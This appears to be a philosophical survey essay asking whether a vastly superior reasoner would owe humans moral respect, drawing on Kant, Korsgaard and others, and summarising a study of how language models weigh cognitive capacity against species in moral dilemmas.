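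Humans could also be worse off without losing any moral status. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the worry that superenhanced beings might be entitled to introduce political institutions too complicated for us to take part in. We already do something similar when we hold elections that some people with cognitive disabilities can't follow. Being excluded from politics wouldn't show that our lives mattered less, any more than it does for children. But a group that can't take part in political decisions may have trouble defending its status.

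Agar concludes that we shouldn't create beings of higher status. Their needs would take precedence over ours, but we have no duty to bring those needs into existence. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong, since they might, for instance, share their discoveries with us. Agar doubts they would share much, because we wouldn't offer rhesus monkeys an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease until every human patient had received it, even if monkeys had suffered in the research. Even if the higher beings were generous, the benefits might not go to the people they had harmed. A cure for cancer could make most humans better off, but it wouldn't help a person the beings had killed to find it.

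## Would a vastly superior reasoner have to count humans as ends in themselves?

Suppose a superior reasoner tries to be consistent, values its own rational agency, and accepts that it must therefore value rational agency in others. Does this commitment cover humans? Whether the reasoner would accept the answer or act on it is a separate question, related to the one Thomas raises in *Moral Equality and Natural Inferiority* (2005) about what it takes, psychologically, to have moral respect for others.

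### Kant on higher beings

Kant answers the question almost in passing in "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), which retells the opening of Genesis as a story about how the first humans might have begun to reason. They discover that they can choose food that they aren't drawn to by instinct, learn some control over sexual desire, and begin to worry about the future. Then one of them tells a sheep that its skin is for him. Kant thinks that someone who claims such a privilege over animals also sees, however dimly, that he may not say the same thing to another human.

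Lenczewska, in *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*, quotes Kant's conclusion that the human thereby enters "an equality with all rational beings, of whatever rank they might be". He can claim to be an end and expect everyone else to regard him as one, and nobody may use him merely as a means. Kant refers here to Genesis 3:22, where God says that the man has become like "one of us", so the equality seems to extend to God and the angels. In his next sentence, Kant explicitly denies that higher beings have a right to do as they please with us, even if their natural gifts are incomparably greater than ours. He bases the equality on our claim to be ends, not on reason as a tool for getting what we want.

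Kant had a very large gap in mind. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he had ranked the inhabitants of the planets by intelligence, with those of Mercury and Venus below us and those of Jupiter and Saturn above us. As Andreanský explains in *Kant a problém mimozemskej inteligencie* (2022), Kant thought that living things further from the sun were made of lighter, finer matter and had clearer, quicker minds. First Things' *Kantian SciFi* quotes him as placing human nature on "the middle rung of the Scale of Being". He suggested that the inhabitants of the outer planets might look on Newton as a mere ape.

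Kant later found these speculations too hypothetical. When a publisher wanted to reprint parts of the book in 1791, Kant allowed only parts that didn't mention extraterrestrials. But he didn't stop believing in them. Andreanský quotes a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant says he is ready to bet everything that at least one visible planet has inhabitants. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that the moral law applies to all finite beings with reason and will. A Saturnian would therefore be subject to the same moral law as Newton, and on Kant's view would owe him the same respect that we do.

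Kant's story doesn't prove that the Saturnian would have to agree. Kant calls the essay a "mere pleasure trip", and the Saturnian could adapt the first human's speech to the sheep, telling Newton that nature gave him his kidneys for the Saturnian's use. Kant also has the first human realise that nothing else on earth can compete with him as the end of nature. If our status depended on having no rival, we would lose it as soon as we had one, and our equality with higher beings would make no sense. So Kant has to rely on the other difference between Newton and the sheep, which is that Newton can claim to be an end.

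A being may not need much reason to make this claim. Lenczewska points out that the first humans understood their equality only dimly, and that people would take many generations to learn to act on it regularly. Kant still grants them this equality from the start. If their grasp of morality was good enough for equality, ours presumably is too, even if a Saturnian found both equally primitive.

### What each ground would give us

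Kant's answer depends on a threshold view. The table compares this view with the other accounts of why a being counts by applying each to Ann, the adult with 12 points of rational capacity, and to a newborn baby. The comparison assumes that the superior reasoner can act on moral principles.

| Why a being counts | What the reasoner would owe Ann | What it would owe a newborn | What could go wrong |
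|---|---|---|---|
| It has enough reason | Full respect | Nothing yet, unless potential or later life counts | The reasoner puts the threshold above us |
| It has some degree of reason | Some weight for her interests | Little or nothing | Ann's relative weight shrinks as the reasoner improves |
| It has enough reason, but a higher threshold exists | Respect, perhaps with weaker protection | Nothing yet, unless potential or later life counts | The rule against using persons protects only the highest group |
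| Things can be good or bad for it | Concern for her good | Concern for its good | The reasoner has no feelings, or gives us no say |
| It can make a useful bargain | Fair terms while the bargain pays | Nothing | The reasoner stops needing us |
| It can make moral laws with others | Respect and a say | Nothing directly | The reasoner thinks we understand too little to take part |
| It belongs to a rational species | Full respect | Full respect | The reasoner judges individuals, or ranks its own kind higher |

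A threshold gives Ann the best protection. Bader holds that dignity comes from belonging to the group over which maxims must be universalisable. If so, the reasoner has to include her whenever it asks whether everyone could act on its maxim. Schwitzgebel thinks people with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status, perhaps because they too have "good enough" capacities. If the threshold is that low, the reasoner can't easily exclude an ordinary adult.

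But the reasoner may have some higher ability that humans lack, besides the ability to set ends and act on principle that it shares with Ann. If it values itself because of the agency they share, consistency requires it to value hers. If it values itself only as a being with the higher ability, it can exclude her without contradicting itself. People who think only rational beings' good matters can exclude a dog in the same way.

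We could test the reasoner with a version of Korsgaard's case about someone who will lose their reason. In this version, a fault is about to reduce the reasoner permanently to Ann's level, and others plan to experiment on it afterwards without its consent. If it thinks this would wrong the being it will become, it already values a kind of agency that Ann has. It could insist that nothing done to its reduced self would matter, but it would then have to explain what the higher ability contributes.

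The stricter principle would be difficult to defend. Kant's lying borrower wrongs the lender because she never agreed to what he is really doing. A superior lender would have the same complaint because it too can agree or refuse. Its greater ability doesn't seem to affect what is wrong with the lie. This doesn't refute a reasoner that keeps to the stricter principle, but it makes the principle look arbitrary. A Kantian who uses this argument to protect Ann can hardly object to the similar argument that a dog's pain matters even though the dog can't reason.

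A scalar view always gives Ann some weight, but how much depends on the shape of the scale. Suppose the reasoner improves itself from 10,000 points to a million. On the simple scale, its headache used to count as much as the headaches of about 830 people with Ann's capacity, and it now counts as much as those of about 83,000. On the scale that levels off, its headache would always count for less than two of Ann's, however much it improved. We can't work out which scale to use just from the idea that reason deserves respect. A scale by itself also doesn't rule out the reasoner using Ann, because it only measures how much her interests count.

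Belonging to a rational species would protect the newborn as well as Ann. *Do only rational humans possess dignity?* argues that all humans have dignity because they belong to the only moral species, the only one that practical reason addresses. If a superior reasoner existed, we would no longer be the only such species. But it would be absurd if discovering moral beings on Saturn took away everyone's dignity on Earth, so dignity must depend on belonging to a moral species, whether or not it is the only one.

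However, the reasoner may have trouble reaching this conclusion from its own case. An artificial mind might be the only one of its design, with no parents, no childhood and no normal adult form. It could value itself as a being that reasons, but hardly as a member of a kind that normally reasons. So consistency might require it to value Ann's reason without giving it grounds to extend the same respect to a human who can't reason.

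### A reasoner without feelings

Korsgaard's argument that animals are ends in themselves starts from a chooser for whom things can be good or bad, and who treats her own good as important to everyone. A superior reasoner might have aims and principles but no feelings. Nothing would then be good or bad for it in Korsgaard's sense, so it would never have treated its own good as important to everyone, and consistency wouldn't require it to treat ours that way. This is an inference from the structure of her argument, but it seems hard to avoid.

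The reasoner could still value its own choices. Like Korsgaard's gardener on a cold morning, it could respect a law it had made for itself, and the cold wouldn't tempt it to stay in bed. If it thinks others should respect its decisions, it has to respect Ann's. It would then have a reason not to deceive or coerce her, though it had no reason to care about her comfort in itself.

This would have strange results. Imagine that Ann and a newborn both need operations, and the reasoner has enough anaesthetic for both. Ann asks for some. Avoiding pain is one of her ends, so the reasoner has a reason to give it to her. The baby can't ask for anything or adopt an end for reasons. Unless someone asked on the baby's behalf, the reasoner might see no reason to prevent its pain.

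Kant's theory partly avoids this problem, because he didn't intend the moral law to depend on having feelings. Andreanský quotes his remark that the law includes even an infinite being, as the highest intelligence. But one of Kant's arguments for helping others depends on the helper's own needs. In the *Groundwork*, a prosperous man wonders why he should help people in trouble. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone were indifferent, but he thinks the man can't will such a world, because he may need help himself one day. A reasoner that would never need help could apparently will it.

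The Formula of Humanity is more useful here, since it requires us to make other people's ends our own as far as possible, whether or not we need anything from them. This gives the reasoner a reason to help Ann, but not obviously a reason to help the baby, because the baby hasn't set any ends.

Perhaps the reasoner could understand that pain is bad without having feelings, by learning from what people say and do, just as a deaf person can know that a neighbour's drumming keeps the street awake. But this understanding helps only if pain gives the reasoner a reason to act regardless of what it already values. Garthoff thinks conscious beings merit concern, so on his view a reasoner that understood the baby's pain and ignored it would be making a moral mistake. On Korsgaard's view, the pain is absolutely bad only because reflective beings commit themselves to treating it that way. A reasoner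 that had never made this commitment could fully understand the pain and ignore it without making a mistake. Garthoff's account therefore gives the baby more protection from such a reasoner than Korsgaard's does.

The reasoner might instead start from its aims, like the unfeeling citizens that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine. It treats the success of its own aims as important, so it has to treat the success of other beings' aims as important too. It must then decide what counts as an aim. If any goal counts, it has to treat a simple chess program's success at winning as important. If only goals chosen for reasons count, the newborn is excluded again. If goals count only in beings that can feel, the newborn's wish for milk counts but the unfeeling reasoner's own aims don't. To include itself and the newborn but exclude the chess program, the reasoner must find some further feature that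 it shares with the newborn.

### Care without a say

A reasoner with feelings might accept Korsgaard's argument but deny that our choices can place it under an obligation. It would then regard us as passive ends. This would still protect us a good deal, because Korsgaard thinks we may not sacrifice an animal's good just to benefit someone else. The reasoner couldn't farm us or infect us to find cures for its own diseases, so it would have to treat us much better than we treat most animals.

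But we would have no say in how it treated us. The poet in Korsgaard's example may stay in her damp cabin, even if it is bad for her, because she is an active end. A reasoner that saw her only as a passive end could carry her home if it thought she would be better off there. Responsible dog owners routinely make such decisions when they choose a dog's food, take it to the vet against its will or have it neutered.

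A sensible reasoner would notice that people usually do badly when others run their lives. It might leave us many decisions because making them is good for us, much as a kind owner lets a dog stop to sniff lamp posts. But that would not give us a right to decide. Suppose Ann refuses, on religious grounds, a treatment that would give her 20 more healthy years. If she is an active end, the reasoner must accept her refusal. If she is only a passive end, the reasoner has to consider how much being overruled would upset her, but 20 years of good health might outweigh that.

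Even if the reasoner always decided well, our position would be insecure. Korsgaard points out that the weak are at the mercy of the strong if they have no rights they can enforce. A dog with a kind owner may have an excellent life, but that life depends on the owner staying kind.

Animals can have some legal protection because humans can enforce laws against other humans. If a farmer starves a horse, a neighbour can report him and the state can take the horse away. Similar protection for humans would probably depend on how many superior reasoners there were. Several with roughly equal power could make laws against mistreating humans and enforce them against each other, though they could also change those laws without asking us. A single reasoner, or a group that always agreed, would have nobody to restrain it.

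The reasoner could try to justify this arrangement by comparing us to children. A five-year-old can refuse an injection and complain that it's unfair, but her parents may go ahead anyway because she doesn't understand what is at stake. This comparison is more worrying than the one with dogs, since the child has some grasp of morality and we still don't let her decide.

Ann differs from the child because she can run her own life. To decide whether to take the reasoner's drug, she needs to know roughly what it will do to her and what will happen if she refuses, but she doesn't need to understand its chemistry. A being so much cleverer than she is should be good at explaining both. If it hasn't tried, it can't fairly use her ignorance as a reason to overrule her.

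But whether someone can run her own life depends partly on the world she lives in. A woman who manages a farm well might be helpless in a foreign city where she can't read the signs. A superior reasoner could make our world so complicated that ordinary adults no longer understood their choices, and then decide for us because we were confused. Ann would still have 12 points of rational capacity, but she could do much less with them.

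If Ann is an active end, the reasoner seems to have a duty to leave her a world she can understand well enough to live by her own decisions. Kant doesn't say this, but it fits his objection to making one person completely dependent on another's good will. The duty might be demanding, because the reasoner would have to give up some improvements that make people healthier or richer but leave them unable to manage their own affairs.

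### How language models weigh capacity and species

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether artificial systems compare beings by capacities or by species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models six dilemmas that psychologists had already put to 296 Americans. In each dilemma, two individuals are dying of a disease and there is medicine for only one. Each individual is a human or a chimpanzee with high or low cognitive capacity. Under the instructions, a human and a chimpanzee at the same level have identical cognitive capacities, and the dilemmas hold the capacity to suffer constant. The models answered each dilemma 50 times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means saving either is equally right.

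| Who is dying | What people preferred | What the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a chimpanzee with equal capacities | The human | All seven were neutral |
| A human with low capacity and a chimpanzee with high capacity | The human | Five preferred the chimpanzee, and two were neutral |
| A human with high capacity and a chimpanzee with low capacity | The human | All but one preferred the human |
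| Two members of the same species with different capacities | The more capable one, but only slightly | Nearly all strongly preferred the more capable one |

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models may give weight to cognitive capacity rather than to species as such. If a superior reasoner decided this way, being human wouldn't help Ann, and she might lose the medicine to anyone who reasoned better.

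However, the results don't show that the models' answers reflect a scalar view. The human with low capacity has the same cognitive capacities as a chimpanzee with low capacity, so may fall below the Kantian line. Someone with a threshold view could also prefer the more capable human, because only that human would clearly be a person. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to compare two people who are both clearly above the line, as Ann and Ben are.

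The dilemmas also concern whom to save, not whom one may use. A doctor might give the last dose to the patient with more to gain from it and still refuse to kill the other patient to make a second dose. Likewise, a model's choice to save the more capable patient is consistent with a rule against using the less capable one merely as a means. Cognitive capacity is also not quite the same as rational nature in Kant's sense.

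The models seem less impartial between species in another set of dilemmas, in which two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and only one can be saved. The models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 animals. They preferred humans more strongly than 224 adults did, and much more strongly than 249 children aged five to nine did. The models may be ranking by capacity, since people usually assume that humans have greater capacities than dogs and pigs. But they may instead have a simple preference for humans that disappears when a question draws attention to capacity.

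Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that their medical dilemmas made cognitive capacity prominent, and that the models may have relied on it for that reason alone. They suggest testing whether models would give similar weight to a clearly irrelevant feature if a question made it equally prominent. They also assume that the models' training data included the psychological tests, so the models might have learned which answers looked ethical.

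The same researchers found that more capable models weren't consistently more likely to condemn statements that discriminate by species. They tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that they classed as speciesist, including one in which the speaker praises a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30%, for example, while its successors Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 condemned 19% and 21%. These results don't support the hope that better reasoners will automatically show more concern for less capable beings. They don't refute it either, because people disagree about whether such statements are wrong and the models cover only a small range of possible abilities.

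Nearly all the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may answer differently. They also learned largely from human writing, so their answers may show more about human opinions than about what a superior reasoner would conclude. The dilemmas involved only humans and animals, so no model had to choose between saving a human and saving a being that reasons far better than any human.
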